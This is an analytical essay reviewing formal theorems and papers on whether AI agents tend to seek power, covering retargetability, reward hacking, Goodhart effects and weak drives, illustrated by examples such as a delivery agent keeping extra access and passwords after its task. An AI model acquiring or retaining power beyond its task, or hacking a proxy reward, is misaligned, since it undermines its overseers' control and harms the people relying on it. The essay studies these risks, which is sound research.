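The part of the 2022 paper most directly relevant to capability is about Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game was long hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. Suppose an agent earns points for the items it holds at the end, and the designers can change how many points each kind of item is worth. The first room contains only a key, so the agent has to leave it to get anything else.

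DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero in published tests on Montezuma's Revenge and never reached the key. Turner and Tadepalli infer that changing how many points each item earns could not get it to leave the first room, because it would never come across the items. They then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, one with a sword in it. If this algorithm stays in the first room with the key, the key must earn more than the sword, so swapping the two values would send it to fetch the sword. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that remembers how to return to places it has found, can probably explore far more of the temple and would be even easier to redirect. From these examples, they speculate that more impressive algorithms are often impressive because changing the reward can redirect them to a wider range of outcomes.

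The paper proves two narrower results. An agent that perfectly maximises points for items leaves the first room under at least three times as many permutations of the points as it stays. A similar result holds for a simple learning agent that tries five actions over 100 rounds and then settles on the one that seemed best. For this agent, permutations favour the other four actions over any single action by four to one. If it explores in a fifth of the rounds, its chance of never having tried the best action is at most about 0.6 per cent. The conclusion about DQN is an inference from published scores, and the paper reports no experiment on how easily Go-Explore can be redirected. Extending the results to advanced agents in the real world also requires assuming that different rewards would instil different goals in them, which Turner and Tadepalli label as speculation.

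Capability and retargetability aren't always linked either. DQN fails the test because it gets stuck in the smaller set of outcomes, but an agent that picks its first move at random is retargetable away from any single move despite having no skill. The DQN example does make it plausible that an algorithm can't be redirected to outcomes it can't find, so being able to reach more outcomes removes one obstacle to retargeting.

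Turner and colleagues made a related calculation about power in 2021. They describe an agent that can end up in any of five final states. Two of these are practically impossible to find by trial and error, because only one of an astronomically large number of actions leads to each. Suppose again that rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that knows nothing about the environment gets an average reward of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it can choose among three of the final states, and to 5/6 once it can choose among all five, so greater reach brings more power, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The direction that offers more power also changes. Two of the three easy states lie to the left, so an agent that can reach only those three has more power on the left, while one that can reach all five has more on the right. But these are averages over many possible goals, and an agent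 whose best state was among the first three gains nothing from discovering the others.

### Many goals, or many plans for one goal

All these theorems hold the options fixed and vary the goal. The argument that a weak drive has more room to influence a capable agent's choices holds the main goal fixed and counts the options that come close to the best. A result that holds for many goals doesn't imply that a given goal has many near-optimal options.

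In the report-delivery example, the four plans have task scores of 90, 89.8, 89 and 80. These scores can be assigned to the plans in 24 ways, and each plan is best in six of them. B, C and D each leave the agent with at least 6 units of access, while A leaves it with only 1, so the assignments favour keeping more access by three to one. The ratio would be the same if the scores were 90, 50, 40 and 30, because it depends only on which plan comes first and not on its margin. But with a tolerance of 1 point, the near-optimal set contains A, B and C in the original example and only A in the new one. A weak drive could therefore affect the choice of plan in the first case but not in the second, and the theorems do not distinguish between them.

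Greater capability can also change the near-optimal set without affecting the majority. If the agent learns to estimate scores more accurately, it may discover that B is much worse than it thought. The list of plans has not changed, so three quarters of the assignments still favour keeping more access.

These results are evidence about what to expect of an agent when we don't know its goals. They therefore don't prove that a more capable agent has more near-optimal plans.

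### Using the theorem on a weak drive

The theorem can apply to weak drives with one extra step. The main objective stays fixed and determines which plans are near-optimal. Those plans are then the options, and the weak drive is the goal that gets permuted.

Suppose an agent with a tolerance of 1 point picks whichever of plans A, B and C its weak drive ranks highest. We don't know what the drive is for, only that it assigns the values 1, 6 and 10 to the three plans in some order. A ranks highest in two of the six orders, so two thirds of the possible drives lead the agent to a plan other than A, as in the Pac-Man table. If a wider search raised the number of near-optimal plans to 100, and A were still the only one that left the agent with little access, that share would be 99 per cent. If the tolerance shrank to 0.2 points, only A and B would remain, and the share would be half. So one version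 of the counting argument supports the claim about greater reach. It implies that even a weak drive for something other than power will often lead to more power, if most near-optimal plans bring it.

Proposition A.11 applies only if the permutations it uses leave the set of options unchanged. This holds if each near-optimal plan leads with certainty to a different outcome, because swapping two of those outcomes gives the same set back. It often fails if plans involve risk. Suppose that one near-optimal plan certainly ends with the agent returning its passwords, while another has a 99 per cent chance of ending with the agent keeping them and a 1 per cent chance that somebody notices and cancels the job. Swapping "returned" and "kept" turns the first plan into one that certainly ends with the passwords kept. No such plan exists, so the proposition guarantees nothing in this case.

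The condition holds if the swapped outcomes are equally good for U and the swap leaves the full set of available plans unchanged. Every plan then has the same value under U as its swapped version, so the swap doesn't change the near-optimal set. The argument is therefore most reliable for exact ties and less reliable for near-ties between risky plans. Turner and colleagues left for future work the case where sets of options are only "almost similar".

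The step also fails for a drive with a small weight, because such a drive, unlike slack, doesn't let P choose freely within the near-optimal set. The agent with a weight of 0.02 chooses A however the access values 1, 6, 10 and 10 are assigned to plans A to D, because the drive can favor another plan over A by at most 0.18 points and B is 0.2 points behind.

If the agent then finds B', which scores 89.95 and brings 6 units of access, the drive can affect its choice. Of all the ways to distribute the five access values, 40 per cent lead the agent to B' and the rest to A. Once it also finds A', which scores 95, that share drops back to zero. At every stage, reassigning the task scores could move the agent to any plan it knew. So greater reach can make an agent easier to redirect by changing its main objective but impossible to redirect by changing its weak drive.

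If we already know that the drive is a liking for power, there are no other drives to permute. The agent takes the plan that gives it the most power within what its tolerance or its weight allows, even if that plan is the only one of its kind.

### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that the count of goals depends on how the modeller chooses to represent the environment. We could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and the 2021 theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going there.

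Suppose again that a single state carries a reward and that the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. In the original environment, one reward function in the orbit makes shutdown optimal and four make entering a room optimal. If Dreamland has 100 states, 100 reward functions make going to Dreamland optimal and four make entering a room optimal.

Thorstad sees two possible responses. Defenders of the theorem can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers can easily remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would realise that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has a good deal of sympathy for this reply, but points out that accepting it means giving up the original argument. If a hundred similar states count for no more than one, we can infer little about how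 likely an agent is to avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown was drawn as one state.

The theorem applies to Dreamland, which satisfies its conditions. The problem is treating every permutation as an equally serious possibility, because most permutations assign very different rewards to states that hardly differ, and few actual goals do that.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the size of the majority also depends on what can have its own reward. If every screen can, the majority in favour of leaving the first room is enormous, because the other rooms and the different scores and inventories produce vastly more screens. If rewards depend only on the four kinds of item, the guaranteed majority is three to one. Adding a million screens that differ only in the pattern on the wall would multiply the first majority without changing the second. Counting features a goal might depend on is therefore much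 more robust than counting states, but choosing those features already requires knowing something about the goal.

Counting actions instead of outcomes can even reverse the answer. Turner and Tadepalli consider a situation in which the player will die unless its first move is down the ladder. The majority is four to one against that move if we count the five possible moves, but most reward functions favour it if we count the outcomes the player can reach afterwards.

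### How many plans are there?

Counts of plans have the same weakness. The delivery task with three trucks and an aeroplane has 6,602,112 optimal plans if different orderings of the same actions count separately and two if they don't, and both counts are correct. A claim that a capable agent "has more near-optimal plans" could therefore be true merely because someone described its plans in more detail. An agent that can plan to the millisecond has more plans in this sense than one that plans by the hour, even if they do all the same things.

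Room is much less sensitive to how finely plans are divided, since splitting a plan into a hundred versions with the same P doesn't raise the highest P in the near-optimal set. If the versions differ in P, the difference matters to the drive and should be included. For a known drive, plans with the same U and the same P can count as one. The formulas for the number of rivals close to the best plan should therefore be read as counting only rivals that differ in power.

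We have no such rule if the drive is unknown. Two plans that differ only in the colour of a chart count as one under a drive for power but as two under a drive for blue charts. The two-thirds figure for plans A, B and C therefore depends on treating these three plans as the right units. If A came in ten versions and some drives cared which version the agent chose, most drives would favour A. Similarly, an agent could return the passwords by email or by post, at any minute of the day and with any of a thousand polite messages, so counting only two ways to return them, against hundreds of ways to keep them, depends on ignoring these differences.

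### What permutations say about an actual agent

Thorstad also argues that permuted goals tell us little about how an actual agent will behave, since an agent pursues the goal it has. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, both inner states on the left at 2, both on the right at 1 and everything else at 0. It will shut itself down. Most permutations of these values would have led it to avoid shutdown, but that matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those permuted goals.

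Thorstad compares this to someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Suppose this person values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values would make the person a robber, but that doesn't show they came close to being one. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of permutations that favour some crime from half to three quarters, yet the person is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, Thorstad expects a superintelligent system with a reasonable upbringing to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, however many harmful alternatives exist.

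Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that counting every permutation equally is a choice, that some permutations may be far more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it's a claim about how hard the design problem is, which the theorem doesn't establish.

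Thorstad's point seems right for main objectives, which training shapes intensively. It may apply slightly less to weak drives, because training puts strong pressure on anything that affects the reward and much less on preferences that rarely do. Chance may therefore play a larger part in which weak preferences a system ends up with. Still, less pressure doesn't make all permutations equally likely. Turner's argument about ordinary training predicts one drive in particular, a liking for power. That argument doesn't rely on counting permutations, so whether it is right doesn't depend on the theorems.

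Turner has since judged that the results about optimal policies have little practical relevance. A footnote in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives one reason to doubt their relevance. Reward changes a network during training, but this doesn't ensure that the trained network will maximise reward in new situations. A theorem about reward-maximising policies may therefore not describe the trained network. The 2022 results don't assume optimality, only that changing the reward changes the outcome in the right way. The proofs don't establish whether this holds for large trained models, which is an empirical question.

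### Later choices make the difference

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. This result and the theorems appear to conflict, but the Pac-Man example shows how they can both be right. An agent that survives can choose between the cherry and the apple. If a coin toss decided which fruit it got, then with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, two permutations would favour the ghost, two would favour the coin toss and two would make them equal. The majority for survival disappears even though the number of fruits is the same, because it came from the agent's ability to pick its favourite afterwards. Gallow likewise finds a lean towards acts that leave more choices open.

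The theorems cover only staying alive and keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture that these tendencies extend to accumulating resources at other agents' expense. As Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might instead close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent that prefers having options also needn't prefer to make them as secure as possible.

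Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to establish how much of the idea survives without assumptions about reward functions or a particular environment. Tarsney compares two positions an agent could move to, each offering a range of lotteries, that is, probability distributions over final outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, but its utilities come from a random process that favours no outcome over any other, rules out no pattern of utilities and almost never makes all outcomes equally good. Tarsney proves four results about when such an agent will choose position X over position Y:

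| How X compares with Y | The agent's choice |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | X is more likely, but not certain |
| X extends the range of lotteries beyond Y's in every direction | X is practically certain |
| X offers more lotteries once outcomes are relabelled | X is at least as likely as Y |
| X extends the range in every direction once outcomes are relabelled | X is more likely, but not certain |

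Gallow objects that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends with no downside, then power is trivially useful. Tarsney replies that simple results can still be informative, because an agent that is better off with more power will take at least a small risk to get it. But real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, where each option offers something the other lacks.

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank all positions and still predict which one such an agent is likelier to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving it a probability of 1/4 and the others 1/12 each. An agent that likes all but one outcome prefers the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome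 and get an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it an expected utility of 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on how many outcomes the agent likes.

This difficulty fades as the agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option is better than absolute power under any utility function, and Tarsney shows by a continuity argument that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The thesis that agents seek power is therefore most predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining overwhelming control. It is much less predictive for agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals face rivals and have to give up other things to pursue power, such as a quiet private life. An agent that expects to do very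 well without seeking power may also choose not to seek it.

A position that offers everything another does and more is at least as good for U, whatever U is (first row of the table). Often the two are exactly as good, because the agent's favourite lottery is available in both. An agent with no weak drive then chooses at random and takes the more powerful position half the time, while an agent with even a slight liking for power takes it every time and gives up nothing. The passwords are such a case if keeping them is free and safe, since an agent that keeps them can still do whatever it could have done without them.

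## What a larger policy set does to a slightly wrong objective

If U is exactly what an agent's designers want, an agent that maximises U + λP has a slightly wrong objective. A proxy is a reward that only approximates what the designers want, and reward hacking occurs when an agent does well on the proxy but badly by what the designers wanted. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true quality of an output and s is an irrelevant feature that the training data happen to reward. Dividing by α gives q + λs, with λ = (1 − α)/α, so a reward that puts 98 per cent of its weight on true quality has a weak drive with a weight of about 0.02.

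### Agreement about every pair of policies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, with no tie under either function. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner cares equally about all three rooms but rewards it only for the attic. If the robot can clean only one room a day, the reward never conflicts with the owner's preferences, because the owner is equally happy with any room. A better robot can clean two. The owner would rather have the bedroom and the kitchen clean than the attic alone, but the reward ranks them the other way round, so it is now hackable.

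The same can happen with a weak drive. At a weight of 0.02, U and U + λP both rank the four delivery plans in the order A, B, C, D. Suppose the agent can also choose at random, following A with a probability of 98.5 per cent and D otherwise. This lottery has an expected task score of 89.85 and gives the agent an average of 1.135 units of access.

| Plan | U | U + 0.02P |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90.02 |
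| Lottery between A and D | 89.85 | 89.87 |
| B | 89.8 | 89.92 |

The lottery is better than B under U and worse under U + λP. But the agent still chooses A, because the value of a lottery is an average of the values of its plans and can't exceed the value of the best one. Randomising can therefore add pairs of options that the two objectives rank differently without changing what the agent does.

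Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose each action with any probability. They prove that any two reward functions disagree in this way over that set, and so are hackable, unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. U + λP ranks policies in the same order as U only if P is constant or a rescaled copy of U. Any other preference for power, however weak, produces a disagreement about some pair of policies.

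The proof is geometric. If we plot policies by their discounted visits, policies of equal value lie on a straight line or a flat surface. Adding λP tilts these surfaces slightly. For any given policy, a thin wedge between the old surface through it and the new one contains policies that are better than the given policy under U but worse under U + λP. If the agent can adjust its action probabilities in every direction, some of its policies fall inside the wedge. This remains true inside the near-optimal set, however small the tolerance.

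With a finite set of policies, the wedge may be empty. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every reward function there is then another that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it and never ranks two policies in the opposite order. They find one by changing the reward gradually until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof needs: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward function can only rise in one direction, rise in the other or stay constant, so two functions that are neither trivial nor equivalent must rank the policies in opposite orders.

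For a weak drive on a finite set, agreement is guaranteed when λR is below the smallest nonzero gap in U between any two plans. The four delivery plans meet this condition, with λR at 0.18 and the smallest gap at 0.2. Wider search makes the condition much harder to meet. If the values of n plans are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the smallest gap between any two averages about 1/n², while the gap between the best two averages about 1/n. With 10,000 plans, these averages are about one hundred-millionth and one ten-thousandth. As an agent finds more plans, its drive will usually reverse the order of some pair of inferior plans long before it changes the agent's choice.

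### How large the disagreements are

The theorem establishes that a disagreement exists, and it may be tiny. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* offers a graded version, which counts a disagreement only if each side prefers its own choice by more than ε. Suppose that plan a beats plan b by more than ε under U, and b beats a by more than ε under U + λP. The drive then has to make up the first difference and add the second, so

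λ(P(b) − P(a)) > 2ε.

No such pair exists once ε reaches λR/2. If the drive for access has a weight of 0.02 and access still ranges only from 1 to 10, the two objectives can't rank a pair of plans in opposite orders with both gaps above 0.09 points, however many plans the agent has.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is mainly about agents that have the right reward but a slightly wrong model of the world. These agents also put some pairs of policies in the wrong order, and small errors add up over time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the predicted probabilities are off by at most one in a million, the graded disagreement is at most about 0.01. An error a hundred times larger raises this limit to about 1. Greater discrimination removes disagreements caused by a wrong model, but not those that come from P, because in that case the agent isn't mistaken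 about anything.

Wahi (2026) proves in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that adding policies to a set never lowers the largest amount by which the proxy overrates any of them. For U + λP, this amount is λ times the highest available P, so it rises only when the agent finds a plan with more access than any it already knew. Finding plan B', which has 6 units of access, changed the agent's choice but not this maximum, because C and D already offered 10.

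Rare but enormous errors are far more dangerous. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider agents whose values stay within α of human values in all but a small fraction β of cases. They prove that, however small α and β are, some such values still lead a strong enough optimiser to the worst possible state. They construct these values by copying human values and adding a thin spike at that state. In their railway example, the agent values three of four switch settings exactly as people do but gives the top score to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. They note that they have shown only that such values exist, and that the spike isn't something training would naturally produce.

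A drive with a small λR has no spikes, and it can lower the chosen plan's U by at most λR. But a wider search can uncover a spike in P itself. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that strong optimisation of a proxy stays useful if the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, and becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail gets heavier. Suppose U is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and P is independent of U and exceeds y with probability 1/y². The highest P among n plans is then roughly √n. At a weight of 0.02, the highest P among 100 plans adds about 0.2 to a plan's combined value, too little to matter against a best U of 2.5. Among a million plans, the highest P adds about 20 at the same weight, against a best U of 4.9. The agent then chooses almost entirely by power and ends up with a plan of roughly average U.

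### A small weight on being well placed

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study an error that closely resembles a liking for power. People often approve of a situation because of what it makes possible later, so a reward learned from their choices may treat that situation as good in itself. The paper models this proxy reward as (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward and V measures how much future reward can be expected from a state.

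Their example has three states. An agent waits in a common state, which has no reward, until it gets an opportunity to move to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. It can then stay there for ever or go on to the goal, which has a large reward, after which it returns to the common state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and an opportunity comes once in 100 steps on average. The best policy passes through the goal about once every 102 steps and earns 99/102, or 0.97, per step. But if V gets just over 2 per cent of the weight, the agent does better on the proxy by staying in the intermediate state, a promising position that it never uses. There it earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share for V, however small, has this result if the goal is valuable enough and opportunities are rare enough.

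This is consistent with the λR limit. The intermediate state's V is about 97 higher than the common state's, so a weight of 2 per cent adds about 2 points per step, and the agent loses 1.97. That weight is large here, even though the goal is worth 100, because the agent reaches the goal so seldom that its average reward is below 1. Even a very small weight on power may be too large if the agent's main reward comes rarely and it can get the reward for power at every step.

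### An agent that knows its environment

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much designers would have to specify about their wishes before a highly capable agent could safely maximise the result. In their model, each policy leads to a probability distribution over outcomes, and the designers value each outcome between −1 and 1. The designers must choose a proxy reward without knowing the details of the environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Capability here means knowing the distribution each policy leads to.

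Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designers' wishes. A humanoid robot with a randomly initialised network will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best expected result of an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to what the designers want. A robot like this might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary function of its camera images. Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be much worse than the contemporary value.

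They prove that a proxy can keep the agent above the threshold T only if it carries enough information about the designers' wishes:

information ≥ (1/p) × D.

D measures how far T lies above v, which is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation:

D = T log(T/v) + (1 − T) log((1 − T)/(1 − v)).

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome. With T = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. The proxy must then carry at least 2,300 bits if p is at most one in a thousand, and at least 2.3 billion bits if p is at most one in a billion.

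The factor 1/p arises because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Describing one good outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, so they need a long list of alternatives, and the agent takes the first one it can reach. If p, the chance that the agent can reach any given outcome, is one in a thousand, the agent will go through about a thousand on average.

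If the two baselines stay the same, being able to bring about more outcomes raises p and so lowers the bound. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would need only one good outcome to aim for, and the bound would fall to 2.3 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every policy an agent gains makes a proxy more dangerous. The proxy's danger comes from combining excellent knowledge of the environment with a poor description of what people want.

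### Limited optimisation

Marklund and colleagues also consider an agent that optimises less hard. It starts from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies and shifts towards those with a higher proxy reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. It therefore chooses each policy with probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(ks), where s is the policy's expected proxy reward and k is the optimisation pressure. At k = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as k grows it approaches full maximisation.

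Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any amount of information above zero, there is a proxy that carries no more than that amount and a level of pressure at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The proof assumes that some starting policies are better than others. If the proxy carries too little information to meet the bound, full pressure leads to catastrophe, so moderate pressure beats both extremes. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It guarantees that a good level of pressure exists but doesn't give designers a way to find it or to estimate how much they would gain.

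Wahi's paper has a small numerical example with the same kind of pressure. A system can give five outputs, and its scorer gives the rarest a score of 1, though its true quality is only 0.1. As the pressure increases, average true quality rises from 0.31 to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the strongest pressure tried.

For a weak drive, limiting the pressure gains very little. Take the delivery plans with a weight of 0.1, at which full optimisation chooses B, and let the agent start by choosing among the four plans at random:

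| Pressure k | Average task score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 89.64 |
| 17 | 89.8003 |
| Unlimited | 89.8 |

Moderate pressure again beats both extremes, but by only 0.0003 points. Full optimisation already comes within λR of the best score, so moderate pressure could never beat it by more than that. Lower pressure also doesn't reliably keep the agent from power. An agent that chooses at random gets 6.75 units of access on average, more than the 6 that come with B, because most plans bring a lot of access.

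### From a wrong goal to a weak drive

The information bound assumes that the designers' values for different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about other blackouts. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by dividing outcomes into cells, with equal values inside each cell and independent values between cells. The bound then depends on the probability that the agent can reach a cell. They argue that reaching a cell may be no easier than reaching a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

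The factor 1/p depends heavily on whether the outcomes in a cell are attainable only together or independently. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with a probability of 1 per cent. If they are attainable only together, the factor stays at 100. If they are attainable independently, the agent can almost certainly reach at least one, and the factor falls to about 1. The second case seems closer to the truth for a broad cell such as "the power grid keeps working", since a competent operator can usually find some way to keep it working. The bound may therefore be much lower for goals that generalise well.

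Even with independent values, the bound isn't evidence that adding a weak drive to a correct U leads to catastrophe. If P and λ are fixed, subtracting λP from the agent's objective recovers U exactly, so the objective contains as much information about what the designers want as U does. In the model, catastrophe comes from a main objective that omits most of what people care about, and a small λ doesn't cause that omission.

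The bound carries over to an agent whose main objective is already poor. A proxy with little information leaves many outcomes tied. In the model, the agent breaks ties using a fixed list of outcome distributions, drawn up without regard to the designers' values. An agent that likes power would break them by power instead. If power is unrelated to what the designers value, ranking by power is just another fixed order, and the bound still applies because adding λP to the proxy adds no information about their wishes. A weak drive for power therefore can't be expected to make up for a poor main objective, and if power tends to come at other people's expense, the agent will probably do worse than one that follows an arbitrary list.

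The model also describes an agent that keeps maximising a fixed reward after deployment, an idealisation that the formula U + λP shares. Marklund and colleagues leave open when systems with frozen parameters, which don't explicitly maximise a reward, are safe.

The same researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, later replaced both baselines in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). They call their earlier use of an agent with an unrelated goal problematic because it depends on what such an agent would happen to achieve. The new upper baseline is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The new lower baseline is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human wishes, such as a Minecraft world that fills with random blocks where a city stood. How catastrophic a result is depends on how far it falls from the upper baseline towards the lower one.

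The upper baseline gives a test for a weak drive. If U is what the designers want, the drive can leave them worse off than having no agent only if λR exceeds the full benefit of the best plan. Suppose the report would score 60 without the agent and 90 with plan A. At a weight of 0.02, access would have to vary by more than 1,500 units among the plans before the drive could cancel the 30-point gain. The four delivery plans differ by at most 9 units, but an agent that can acquire whole data centres might well have plans that differ by more than 1,500.

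## Several weak drives at once: which one uses the room

An agent with a slight liking for power probably has other slight preferences too. It might prefer to save effort, to leave people undisturbed or to do things as it did them before, and any of these can settle the choice between near-optimal plans. With two weak drives, the agent maximises

U + λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂.

Two weak drives, P₁ and P₂, with weights λ₁ and λ₂, act together as a single drive, λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂. They can therefore lower U by at most λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are the ranges of P₁ and P₂. How much P₁ gains depends on both weights and on whether plans that score well on P₁ score well or badly on P₂.

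### Access against interruptions

Suppose the agent delivering the report puts a weight of 0.1 on access, which alone would move it from plan A to plan B. It also slightly dislikes interrupting people, and each interruption subtracts 0.08 points from a plan's score. It has to ask five colleagues for the extra access under plan B and eight under plan C.

| Plan | Task score U | Access | People interrupted | Combined value |
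|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 0 | 90.1 |
| B | 89.8 | 6 | 5 | 90.0 |
| C | 89 | 10 | 8 | 89.36 |
| E | 89.7 | 6 | 0 | 90.3 |

If the agent knows only A, B and C, it stays with A. B's extra access is worth 0.5 points, but its five interruptions count for 0.4 points against it, and it scores 0.2 points worse on the task. The agent therefore avoids the interruptions even though they count for less than the access. A drive needs less weight to determine the choice when it favours the plan that is best for U than when it opposes that plan.

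Now suppose the agent searches further and finds plan E, in which it gets its permissions through an automated form and interrupts nobody. It chooses E, which satisfies both drives. Its dislike of interrupting people had limited its access only because it knew no way to get more without interrupting someone. When one weak drive is relied on to restrain another, a wider search is likely to undermine that restraint.

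When plans have many adjustable details, the conflict can be a matter of degree. Suppose U falls by half the squared distance from its peak, and each drive raises its own P at a rate of 1 in some direction. If c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, the agent gains

λ₁ + cλ₂

of P₁. If the drives concern unrelated details, c is 0 and each gains as much as it would alone. If they are directly opposed, c is −1, and with weights of 0.01 for access and 0.02 for its rival, the agent ends up with 0.01 less access than if it had no weak drives at all.

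Crowding among drives matters more when the agent has few plans. Suppose that two plans tie in U, that several independent drives, including one for power, influence the choice, and that the weighted difference between the plans on each drive is normally distributed with the same spread. The agent then picks the plan with more power 75 per cent of the time with two drives, 60 per cent with ten, and 53 per cent with a hundred, which is close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

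### Effort, habit and earlier behaviour

Power usually takes work to get. If each unit of access requires an extra step, and the agent counts a step as a loss of 0.05 points, a liking for access with a weight of 0.02 has no effect. But a dislike of effort favours whatever happens by default, so it favours keeping power when giving it up takes an extra step. An agent that has delivered its report and still holds its passwords must take a step to return them, so even a slight dislike of effort is enough to make it keep them.

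Saving money is a similar consideration. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 language models as shoppers, and 13 leaned towards the cheaper product, by between 15 and 34 percentage points. Price had somewhat less influence when customer ratings gave the models a strong reason to choose. However, a shopper may well count price as part of the task, so their preference for cheaper products is only loosely comparable to a weak drive.

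Habits from earlier training are a more likely rival. Developers train a language model to predict human text, then train it with rewards, often with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty. Under that policy, each answer's probability is proportional to its earlier probability times e^(R/β), as in Marklund and colleagues' model of limited optimisation, but here R is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty.

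Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep the same relative odds they had in the earlier model. If the earlier model returned its passwords nine times as often as it kept them, and both choices earn the same reward, the trained model also returns them nine times as often.

A small reward for access can weaken or reverse this habit, depending on β. If keeping the passwords earns an extra 0.1 points and β is also 0.1, the odds of returning them fall from nine to one to about 3.3 to one. If β is 0.01, the same reward leads the model to keep the passwords more than 2,000 times as often as it returns them.

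A model can keep its old habits even without an explicit penalty for changing them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. They accepted any even digit as the answer for an even one, so many policies were equally correct. Reinforcement learning tended to find a policy close to the network's original behaviour, whereas training on fixed example answers could move the network much further away. They argue that this happens because reinforcement learning has the model try its own answers and makes the successful ones more likely, so it mostly builds on what the model already does. They also found that reinforcement learning changed a three-billion-parameter language model less than training on examples did.

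These experiments didn't involve power. If the result carries over to choices that do, a model's choices between equally rewarded plans will depend a good deal on its earlier training. Human text describes both people who hoard power and people who give it up, so this training could lead the model to favour either.

### The order of the search

A search procedure can favour some plans even when the objective does not. Paredes (2023), in *Structural Bias in Heuristic Search (Student Abstract)*, observed this in A* search. Paredes, Frank and colleagues, in *Planning Bias*, give an example with two routes of three steps each. One goes through state i and the other through state j, and both then go through state k to the goal. The remaining distance is 2 from either i or j, but the program estimates it as 0.5 from i and 1.75 from j.

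A* therefore estimates the total as 1.5 through i and 2.75 through j. Because the estimate through i is lower, it continues from i, reaches k, and goes on from k before it turns to j. When it later reaches k through j, it has already found an equally good route there and discards the new one. It always returns the route through i because it underestimated that route's total more.

Breaking ties at random doesn't help, since the estimates for i and j never tie. Whenever the program finds another equally good path to a state, it could instead toss a coin to choose between the old path and the new one, but this favours paths found later. With three such paths, the last one found is kept half the time and the other two a quarter each. Giving later paths lower odds would correct this if the program found every path, but A* saves time by stopping before it has done so.

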